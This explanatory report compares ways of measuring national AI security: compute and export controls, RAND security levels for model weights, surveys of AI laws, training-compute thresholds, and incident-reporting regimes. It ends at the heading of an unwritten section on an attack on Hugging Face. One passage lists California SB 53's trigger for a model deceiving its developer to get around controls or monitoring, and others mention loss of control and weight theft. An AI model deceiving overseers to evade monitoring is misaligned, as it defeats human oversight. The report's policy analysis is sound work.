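According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has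 about 989 × 16, or 15,800, units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, and the data centre in Malaysia is 13 times over it. Chips in separate buildings are counted together if the operator runs them as one linked system. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Suppose a Boston laboratory replaces the Beijing one. The remote-access requirement would no longer apply, although the chips have not moved and the owner is the same.

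Suppose instead that an American company buys the site and keeps the Beijing laboratory as its customer. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts qualifying American companies. New chips for the site could therefore be exempt from the location-based requirement but still need a licence because of who uses them. The rule thus combines location, ownership and use, which a table of national shares can't do.

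A data centre's location, owner and user don't show who made the model it runs. An American company could use an American-owned data centre in the United States to run a Chinese model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

### Why compute is tempting as a proxy

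Compute has advantages over papers and strategies as a measure. It is physical and expensive, so a government can't raise its total just by announcing new data centres, at least if the index leaves out planned sites. Smuggling shows that countries can hide chips, but pretending to have them is much harder.

Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also takes enormous amounts of compute. A country without any can't train one, and its testers have to rent computers or rely on the developer's. Testing a model takes far less compute than training it, though, so a fairly small public cluster may be enough for an AI security institute.

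The best argument for measuring compute is that governments can regulate it. Software is easy to copy, but a data centre has an address, a power connection and an owner. The supply chain is also narrow. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses ways to verify where chips are, which would help regulators enforce export controls. However, a country's compute score doesn't measure whether it regulates its compute.

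### Power to build, and something to lose

Protection has probably not grown nearly as fast as the world's compute. A country's compute score could triple even if the country froze its testing budget and dismissed half its inspectors.

More compute can also mean more danger. A country with large data centres can build more powerful systems, and it has more for an enemy to attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to impose costs on a rival. An index that treats compute as a strength would raise a country's score for having data centres without measuring how well they are protected.

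Compute also partly reflects a country's wealth, because chips are expensive and cost about the same everywhere. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper (Lokshin 2026), models trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost, so the cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between countries, and cheap electricity rarely makes a poor country a successful exporter. Access to finance, stable regulation and contracts that buyers trust matter more. Data centres would then tend to go to well-governed countries, which might support using compute as a measure, but a well-governed country can still have nobody who tests models.

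Compute would also work badly in a composite index. On the min-max scale, with the lowest country at zero, the United States would score 100 and China about 14. All the other countries together have 18% of the compute, and a single country with that much would score only 25. A country with good data centres would therefore score almost the same as one with none. A logarithmic scale would spread the scores out, but compute would still be the wrong measure of AI security capability.

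### Dividing by compute

Compute may be more useful as a denominator in an index. Dividing a country's testing staff, or its reported incidents, by its compute could help show whether protection is keeping up with the size of the industry.

In a hypothetical comparison, country A has 200 people who test models and 2 million H100-equivalents, or one tester per 10,000, while country B has 20 testers and 50,000 H100-equivalents, or four per 10,000. B's ratio is four times higher, but if a thorough test of one frontier model takes 50 people, B can't do it at all. And if A's compute grows 3.3 times in a year while its staff stays the same, its ratio falls by 70%, even if its companies release no more models than before. The number of frontier models would be a better denominator for testing staff.

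Dividing a country's incidents by the compute it hosts has a different problem, which is that the compute may serve people elsewhere. If the data centre in Malaysia serves users in Europe, the harm and any records of it would be in Europe. Malaysia would appear to have few incidents for its compute, and a country that imports all its AI services would appear to have a very high rate. The right denominator is the compute that serves each country's residents, but nobody seems to publish that.

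The ratio works best when both numbers describe the same buildings. One example is the share of a country's AI compute in sites that an independent inspector has checked. That share would be hard to raise without more inspections or fewer unchecked sites. Knowing what the inspectors found would be even better.

### How well do developers guard their models?

Model weights are an obvious thing to inspect. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Anyone who steals that file gets the trained model without paying for the training, and can train it further to ignore its restrictions.

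RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It then sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
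| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer's security level (SL) measures security much more directly than a chip count does, because a developer moves up only by making its model weights harder to steal. The higher levels require measures such as encrypting the weights, restricting access to very few people and limiting how much data can leave the system. RAND judged in 2024 that the highest level, SL5, was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

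The public knows little about which RAND security levels developers have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter security to protect its model Claude Opus 4 from criminal groups and other non-state attackers. It left the most sophisticated state attackers out of scope, which to an outsider sounds roughly like SL3. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND levels, starting at SL2, for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, but these are targets that the company could miss. No leading developer appears to have published an outside audit that gives it a RAND level.

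Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of defences would help a thief. But an auditor could inspect a company in private and publish only its security level. A government could then report the level for every site that stores a frontier model.

A measure of data-centre security should report the lowest security level (SL) among the sites that hold a copy of a model. If a company keeps copies at four SL4 sites and one SL2 site, the average is still 3.6, but a thief needs only one copy and will go to the SL2 site. That site may be abroad, where the developer's own government has less power to inspect it.

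The United States has recently loosened its policy on model weights. A January 2025 rule created an export-control category for some weights, but the government announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A November 2026 rule formally removed the category, as Morrison Foerster notes. America's share of world compute does not reflect this change in policy.

Security levels also don't apply to open-weight models, which include many of China's best, because anyone can download the weights without stealing them. Protection for those models depends on what the developer checked before release and what users' governments do afterwards.

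## Laws: two surveys of 2026 that separate rules from force

What a government can demand of an AI company depends mostly on its laws. The easiest way to compare countries' laws is to count them, and nearly every country does well if the count is generous. Adeleke and colleagues found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 of 135 countries, but the average country scores only about 35 out of 100 on their index. Stanford HAI reports that emerging economies accounted for more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024, but warns that its data show what governments published, not how well they carried it out.

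Counting laws instead of strategies is only a little better, because two AI laws can have opposite aims and still each add one to a country's total. In March 2025 Utah passed a law that makes mental health chatbots disclose that they are AI and forbids sharing their users' personal data. Three weeks later Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which protects people from undue government limits on their use of computing power.

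Two surveys published in the summer of 2026 are more detailed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Josephine Schwab and four colleagues, breaks laws and guidelines into single provisions and records whether each one is binding. The survey by Adeleke and colleagues scores whole documents and covers far more countries and more topics.

### Twenty jurisdictions, one provision at a time

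Schwab and colleagues covered 19 countries and the European Union. They chose places where no frontier model developer has its headquarters, so these governments have to deal with models built elsewhere. Britain is on the list even though Google DeepMind is based in London and the company's grade earned the country points in the *Global Index for AI Safety*.

The survey follows four kinds of rule, roughly in the order in which a model moves from the laboratory to the public:

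- Systemic risk assessment: somebody must look for dangers that could disrupt a whole sector or society.
- Evaluation and verification: somebody must test a model or check what its maker claims about it.
- Prohibitions and monitoring: the law bans certain uses, abilities or results, and may name somebody to watch for breaches.
- Serious incident reporting: somebody must tell an authority after serious harm has occurred.

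Schwab and colleagues count only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. A document qualifies if it defines such models (or a type of them, such as generative AI) or responds to a risk that they in particular create. This excludes many ordinary AI laws. Adeleke and colleagues praise a binding Peruvian decree that covers 13 of their 17 policy topics, more than any other country in the Global South. But Schwab and colleagues list only prohibitions for Peru, presumably because the decree deals with AI in general.

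Schwab and colleagues record a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher has searched all the official sources with a fixed set of terms and found nothing, and an outside expert has seen the results and could not add a document. If the search was incomplete, they enter "coverage uncertain". Researchers usually leave a blank when they find no rule, so the reader can't tell whether the country has none or nobody looked. Schwab and colleagues found no rule for South Africa in any of the four areas. The only candidate was a draft AI policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026.

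A confirmed absence may still be a rule that the search missed, since the team had no fluent reader of Arabic, German, Hebrew or Korean and relied on AI translation with human checks. The number of absences is also hard to interpret. The dataset has 205, but 20 jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so many absences must concern single documents. A country that publishes many narrow guidelines could therefore have more recorded absences than a country that publishes nothing.

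### How one article becomes a record

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their general-purpose models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The researcher first checks that the document belongs in the survey. The AI Act defines general-purpose models, gives named actors duties and is in force, so it passes, and it counts as hard law that applies across all sectors. The researcher then copies out the article and fills in a form. The individual records aren't public, but under the codebook this one should look roughly like this:

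| Field | Entry for Article 55(1)(a) |
|---|---|
| Area | Evaluation and verification |
| Who has the duty | Provider of the model |
| Wording | Must |
| Type of test | Red-teaming (adversarial testing) |
| Who does the testing | Provider |
| Independence | Self-assessment |
| What they test | A general-purpose model with systemic risk |

The "independence" row is a little disappointing because this evaluation duty, one of the strongest in the survey, lets a company test its own model.

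The form records a rule's wording separately from its legal force. A Japanese guideline on government purchases of generative AI also uses the language of requirements, but it is soft law, meaning official guidance that creates no legally enforceable duty. A survey that recorded only the wording would not distinguish the Japanese guideline from the European article.

### Many rules, little force

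Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Nine of the 20 jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, and the United Arab Emirates has them only in a financial free zone in Dubai.

| Country | Documents | Provisions | Binding provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 |
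| India | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Britain has far more documents than South Korea. But Britain's 12 binding provisions are all in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none of them puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. South Korea's AI law puts duties on the companies that build such models.

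The survey's summary gives sixteen jurisdictions with rules in at least three of the four areas, while its conclusion gives fifteen. Taiwan seems to account for the difference, since a table shows it as having rules on evaluation but the text lists it among the places with none. On either count, most of the jurisdictions surveyed cover at least three areas, usually in non-binding documents.

Evaluation is the clearest example. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, but only six are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is the European article. The text identifies the other as Article 30 of South Korea's AI law, but according to the summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on a developer. The safest conclusion is that at most one jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

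The provisions on risk assessment and the prohibitions also have gaps. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require anyone to send the results to an authority, so a company can find a serious danger and not report it. Of 127 prohibitions, 56% don't specify who would detect a breach. Absolute bans are worse, with 27 of 39 naming no way to detect violations. Many of these are in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints or ordinary policing.

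### Compute thresholds in law

The EU and South Korea are also the only places in the survey where a duty depends on a property of the model itself. In both, that property is the compute used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (single calculations with numbers).

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. South Korea uses 10^26 too, but a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of how severe its risks are.

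A common rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. Three invented models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, show what the gap between the thresholds means:

| Weights | Training operations | Above the EU line? | Above the California line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
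| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 29 days to cross the European threshold and more than nine months to cross the Californian one.

A threshold helps a regulator because a company can estimate the number before training starts, and the number is much harder to dispute than a phrase like "advanced AI". In most of the survey's jurisdictions, a company instead has to work out whether its product fits a written description.

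But training compute is itself a proxy for what a model can do. A developer with better methods can get the same abilities from fewer operations, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can pick up some of the larger model's skills. A model can also become more capable after training if it gets more time to work on each question or access to tools such as a web browser. A specialised biology model might be dangerous at a fraction of either threshold. Training compute also doesn't measure how well the company guards the weights or who uses the model. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps with some of these problems, if someone notices those models in time.

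The threshold would be an awkward indicator in an index. A lower threshold covers more models, which looks like better protection, but it also gives the same inspectors more models to examine. California's law raises a different problem, because it doesn't count toward the United States in either survey. Schwab and colleagues left the country out, and Adeleke and colleagues count only national rules.

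### How the responsible AI index scores a law

*Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sorts its indicators into five equally weighted dimensions: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. "Safety and Security" is one of four policy indicators in the trust and safety dimension, and policy makes up 60% of each dimension. The indicator therefore makes up 1/5 × 1/4 × 60%, or 3%, of the total, so a country could have no AI safety policy and lose only three points out of 100.

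The 22 points for each policy indicator break down as follows:

| What earns the points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 |
| Government initiatives | 6 |
| Applies to all sectors | 1 |
| Government consulted the public or other stakeholders | 1 |
| Provisions for putting it into practice | 1 |
| Covers the topic fully | 1 |

A guideline earns seven of the 12 points for document type and a draft earns one, so adopting a law rather than just drafting it raises the score a lot. Where the scoring table separates binding from non-binding versions of a document, the binding version earns only one point more, 12 instead of 11 or 11 instead of 10. A country that made its non-binding policies on all 17 topics binding and changed nothing else would gain 1/22 of the policy marks, or 2.7 points in the final score.

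The index cuts a document's score by 10% if the document exempts defence and security, which can lower the score more than being non-binding does. A perfect binding law with such an exemption gets 16 × 0.9 = 14.4 points, while an equally thorough non-binding policy without one gets 15.

The points for putting a law into practice are even harder to defend. A law earns half a point for naming a body to implement it and another half for providing for monitoring. The researchers record whether a strategy comes with a budget, but not whether a law does. Among government initiatives, a training workshop can earn as much as an independent oversight body. The index contains useful information about legal force and implementation, but very little of it affects the score.

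### The binding gap between rich and poor countries

The underlying data are more informative than the ranking. In the Global South, 78% of framework cases are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. Adeleke and colleagues count one case for each topic that a country's frameworks cover.

European law explains part of the gap. Three EU laws, on AI, digital services and data protection, count as national frameworks in the index on ten topics. The index covers 21 EU members, so these laws can account for up to 210 binding cases. They can also raise a member's score substantially. The ten topics make up an average of 55% of the policy marks across the five dimensions. If EU law earned 14.4 of 22 points on each topic, a member would get 0.55 × 14.4/22 × 60, or about 22 points out of 100, without passing a law of its own. EU members hold 15 of the top 20 places.

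France ranks fourth in the index and Germany sixth. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, neither has a binding national law that imposes duties on general-purpose AI. The two results are compatible because European law protects people in France. But an official who wants to learn from the French government's own work would get the wrong idea from the index.

Growth figures have the same weakness. Between the two editions of the index, Adeleke and colleagues counted 76 cases in which a country gained enforceable rules on a topic, 67 in developed economies and nine in developing ones. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 67, so without it developed economies would have 16.

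Timing also distorts the comparison. In the scores reported by EU-Africa Chamber, the Kyrgyz Republic has 51.64 points and South Korea has 47.69. The Kyrgyz Digital Code of July 2025 does provide a real safeguard, since it lets people object to automated decisions and take them to a regulator or a court. But the index's data end in September 2025, so they exclude the South Korean decree of January 2026 that sets the compute threshold.

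### What the statistical audit can establish

The audit of the responsible AI index recalculated the ranking in 47 ways. The top and bottom of the table changed little, but under the simpler, linear methods about a third of countries moved more than ten places. The audit also found that one indicator, on fairness and discrimination, had a correlation of 0.93 with the overall score for its dimension, which makes it partly redundant.

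The biggest shifts in rank came from geometric averages, which heavily penalize any zero score. Many countries have zeros because responsible AI policy is new. The published ranges for each country exclude the versions that use geometric averages and the most extreme results, so they understate how much a different method could change a country's rank.

The methodology describes the audit as independent, but Daniela Benavente, whom the main report thanks for its statistical review, is also one of the methodology's seven authors. This doesn't make the calculations wrong, and publishing 47 alternatives is more than most index makers do. But an audit of this kind only tests whether the ranking holds up when the index is calculated differently, not whether people in high-ranking countries are safer, which the index doesn't claim to measure.

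### When indices feed on each other

Schwab and colleagues calculated a score for each country in their sample to show that the sample covered a wide range. The score is based partly on other rankings, including Oxford Insights' readiness index, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index and Stanford's vibrancy tool. Countries that founded an AI safety institute receive full marks on one indicator.

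If someone reused this score to measure AI security, a country that opened an institute would earn points directly. It might earn more through Oxford Insights, if that index also gives credit for the institute. Several sources would then make the country look well protected, though all of them had counted the same institute. The direct effect is small, at about 2% of the total, but the agreement between the sources would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

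Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings, which makes the points for institutes particularly odd.

Schwab and colleagues used the score only to check their sample, and they note that it predicts the laws badly. France ranks first on the score but has no binding national law of the relevant kind, while Brazil ranks 12th and has 18 binding provisions. Because they coded the laws separately, the score's borrowed components don't affect the survey's main results.

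A subtler circularity does affect them. The researchers based their definitions and their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, and then found that the EU covers all four areas most completely. They acknowledge this, and to compensate they set their threshold for systemic risk below the EU's. The responsible AI index also draws on the AI Act for its list of unacceptable government uses. Both that index and the *Global Index for AI Safety* include the UN telecommunications agency's cybersecurity index. When two indices agree about a country, they may be using the same data.

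### Does a law protect anyone without inspectors?

The argument for treating law as a good proxy is that laws last. A president can quickly revoke an executive order, as President Trump did with his predecessor's order on AI safety, and a minister can withdraw a draft, as happened in South Africa. In Chile, a bill that would make evaluations mandatory has been before the legislature since 2024, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. If the bill had already become law, the new government would have needed a vote to repeal it.

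Law also applies to companies that don't want to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the world's most capable testers, but it has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers haven't signed it.

But the survey also has good examples of guidance that works without a law. A Japanese expert explained that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", since they want to keep selling to the government. In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence. An expert on Chile described a consumer agency's recommendation that got shopping chatbots to identify themselves as AI, despite early resistance from industry. A count of binding provisions gives Japan zero, which is surely too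 low. Three anecdotes can't show how common this is, though, and a company with no government contracts and no licence to lose has much less reason to comply.

Anton Leicht, an analyst whose essays Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, makes a broader case against relying on law. He argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against the big developers. He thinks countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. Schwab and colleagues reply that these countries mostly do this already. Their rules apply to banks, courts, online platforms and government buyers, which existing regulators can reach.

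The disagreement is partly about which danger matters most. A bank regulator can stop a bank from using a faulty model to approve loans, but it can't make a foreign developer test whether the model helps people build weapons. That requires a government to impose a binding duty on the developer and to have an office that can enforce it. Some kinds of protection therefore require a law, but a law on its own is weak evidence that anyone is protected.

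### What is known about enforcement

The best available data cover who has the power to enforce rules. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI, and 48% of them have enforcement powers. Of the 31 that governments created for AI, only four have them. One is the EU's AI Office, two are in the United Arab Emirates, and the fourth is a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. Most of the enforcement power belongs to older regulators, which may know little about AI.

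Adeleke and colleagues found signs of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active. The figure for developing economies was 45%. What counts as implementation varies a lot. Training courses and workshops were the most common activity, in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation.

Neither survey counts inspections, fines or orders, or shows how many engineers or lawyers a regulator employs. Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's formal powers, but not its staff, budget or technical skill.

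The EU's AI Act will probably provide the first serious enforcement record, but it is taking effect in stages. The first bans took effect before the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could fine those providers only from 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job, were originally due in August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. This proposal led to the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act.

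The power to fine model providers is about four months old, so it's too early to judge the Act by its fines. Few fines could mean that companies obey, the AI Office is still investigating, or it lacks the staff to investigate. Schwab and colleagues cite an October 2025 analysis that describes the office as under-resourced for its task. The office has bought outside help, including from METR, an American research organisation that tests frontier models and advises it on the risk of losing control of AI.

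The Act's most detailed safety rules are also in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. Providers can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but they are formally presumed to comply only if they follow official technical standards, and the EU has none yet for general-purpose models. For now, an official would learn more from the number of technical staff at the AI Office and the number of models they have examined than from the number of fines.

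## Incident reporting: why a higher count can be good news

The EU's AI Office has barely begun to enforce its rules, so an official looking for results might count failures instead. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that harmed somebody, or could have but didn't (a near miss). As of July 2025, experts had not agreed on a definition of an AI incident.

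Better record-keeping can raise a country's incident count, as it can raise the number of recorded COVID-19 deaths, even though an incident count seems closer to harm than a count of papers, chips or laws. If a country improves its safeguards and its record-keeping in the same year, its count could rise or fall.

### Press databases and compulsory reports

Most published counts come from the press. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review each submission and decide whether AI was involved enough to include it. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect cases from news in many languages. It averaged 326 a month over the six months to January 2026, when it peaked at 435. At that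 average, it would record about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025.

Even counts from the same monitor can differ widely. The *Global Index for AI Safety* reports 7,979 incidents for 2024, using OECD monitor data only up to October. Stanford HAI's chart of the monitor's data shows no month before January 2026 above 435, which would limit those ten months to 4,350 incidents. Stanford HAI seems to have left out hazards, which are events that might have led to harm, and this may explain much of the gap. The OECD may also have revised its data in the meantime.

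The other kind of record consists of reports that companies must send to an authority. These can cover failures that no journalist has heard of, but the public rarely sees the reports.

### Which failures make the news

A failure enters a press-based database only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and gets a journalist interested. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases, and may underrepresent less accessible regions. The OECD monitor covers more languages, but it also misses incidents that the press didn't report.

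Press freedom probably also affects incident counts. Suppose police in two countries each arrest the wrong man because of a faulty facial match. The arrest becomes an incident in the country where his lawyer talks to a newspaper, but not in the one where a reporter would risk prison for writing about it. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for AI, but it should lower the counts for the governments that most need scrutiny.

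An incident is also more likely to be reported if it involves someone famous. In March 2025 the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about scammers who used fake videos of him to win the trust of his fans, mostly older women, some of whom sent money. Stanford HAI gives this as an example of an AI incident. A scammer who uses an unknown man's face can do the same damage without making the news. The example also covers many scams, with an unknown number of victims, while another incident may involve one person and one chatbot.

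Companies know of many more failures than the press does. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed organisations outside China, and 8% reported AI incidents in 2025. Half of those had three to five incidents, up from 30% the year before. If 8% of just 10,000 companies had three incidents each, that would make 2,400 incidents, more than six times the AI Incident Database's worldwide total.

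The founder of the AI Incident Database writes that safety data is probably at an impasse, and that companies need to integrate their legal and engineering departments better. Presumably the lawyers see reasons not to discuss faults that the engineers want to discuss.

Software can make existing incident records easier to compare. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which a language model classified incidents by severity, cause and other features. After the researchers refined its instructions, the model agreed with human reviewers at least as well as they agreed with each other. Researchers could use these classifications to count serious incidents separately from trivial ones, but not to find incidents missing from the records.

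### Country A and Country B

Suppose two countries are the same size and use AI equally heavily. Country A has 100 incidents in a year and records 80 of them. Country B has 200 and records 40.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded incidents | 80 | 40 |
| Share recorded | 80% | 20% |
| Unrecorded incidents | 20 | 160 |

B has twice as many incidents as A but looks twice as safe on the raw count, because B's regulator doesn't know about 160 of them. If B then builds a decent reporting system and records half of its incidents, its count will rise from 40 to 100. Newspapers will report a 150% rise in AI incidents that year, even though the actual number didn't increase.

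The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives higher scores for lower counts, so it would place B above A on incidents. The team says this part of the index measures the challenges a country faces, with a lower score indicating "more exposed safety issues". Those challenges are reasonable to track, but the team adds this score to the points countries earn for their safeguards. If the six pillars count equally, the incidents dimension is worth up to 8.3 points, as much as having an AI law, so B could make up for having no law by not looking for incidents.

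An official can't observe the actual number of incidents, but she can estimate it if she has two separate lists. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For incidents, the formula is:

estimated total = (incidents on list 1 × incidents on list 2) ÷ incidents on both lists

Suppose A's newspapers report 50 incidents and its regulator receives reports of 60, with 30 on both lists. A has recorded 50 + 60 − 30 = 80 incidents, and the estimated total is 50 × 60 ÷ 30 = 100. B's lists have 22 and 20 incidents, with only two in common. B has therefore recorded 40 incidents, and its estimated total is 220, fairly close to the true 200. An estimate based on two matches is imprecise, but such a small overlap suggests that both lists are missing many incidents.

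The method assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than others to appear on the second. But a news story may prompt a company to file a report, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The method also requires a regulator that lets researchers compare its list with press reports.

### What aviation and hospitals found

Older industries generally treat a steady flow of reports as a sign that the system works. If an airline's pilots never reported a near miss, its safety managers would worry. The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits incident reporting with contributing to major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and by reporting they can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from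 General-Purpose AI* draws on nine such systems in safety-critical industries and examines, among other choices, whether a regulator or a separate agency should receive the reports.

Evidence from hospitals only partly supports this view. Howell and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed about 5.9 million reports from English hospitals over a decade. About 70% of the incidents had harmed nobody, and 0.9% had led to severe harm or death. Hospitals with higher reporting rates faced fewer legal claims per bed, but reporting rates had no significant link with death rates or patient satisfaction. A high count therefore doesn't show whether a hospital is safe or dangerous.

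For AI, the 70% may be more useful than the total. If most reports concern events that hurt nobody, people are catching problems early. A system that records only disasters can't catch them early, and most of the new AI laws come close to creating that kind of system.

### Who must report what

| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
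| California, Senate Bill 53 | Frontier developers | Certain deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only some deception | Yearly summary from 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious harm to people, property, rights or critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the code | No | No duty to publish reports |
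| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents", as in California | 72 hours | Probably as in California | Annual reports from a new state office |
| China | Generative AI providers and network operators | Illegal output, or a serious cybersecurity incident | No fixed deadline for output, 1 to 4 hours for cybersecurity | No | No duty to publish reports |
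| South Korea | Developers above a compute threshold | No separate report for each incident | None | No | No duty to publish reports |

As of early December 2026, none of these authorities appears to have released a count.

California's law is the most closely studied. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
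- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Under this law, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as long as nobody got hurt. Only the deception trigger can apply before harm occurs.

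A California report also contains little detail. It has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the cause or the remedy. Developers file confidentially through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027, and violations can cost up to $1 million each.

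The EU's code of practice requires much more of the companies that sign it. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), they must report the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and any corrective action. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also watch the media, research papers and incident databases for failures of their own models. The AI Act itself sets no deadline in days for these models and only requires providers to report without undue delay.

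New York copied part of California's approach but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, members of the public can also report incidents, and reports must contain the same four items as in California. Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which can accept federal reporting rules as an alternative, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

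China has two separate reporting duties. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal output to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. Its general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other operators four hours. Those are the shortest deadlines in the table. A model failure that neither produces illegal content nor causes a cybersecurity incident might fall under neither duty. South Korea's AI law requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to send the results to the science ministry, but it sets no deadline for reporting an individual failure.

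*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that reports elsewhere travel through channels built for other purposes. A regulator may hear about an AI failure because it already supervises the company involved. The survey also cites a comparison of California and the EU by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither requires reporting near misses or adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report. If the same fault caused $2 million of damage in each of 1,000 incidents, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would meet California's threshold.

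### The attack on Hugging Face

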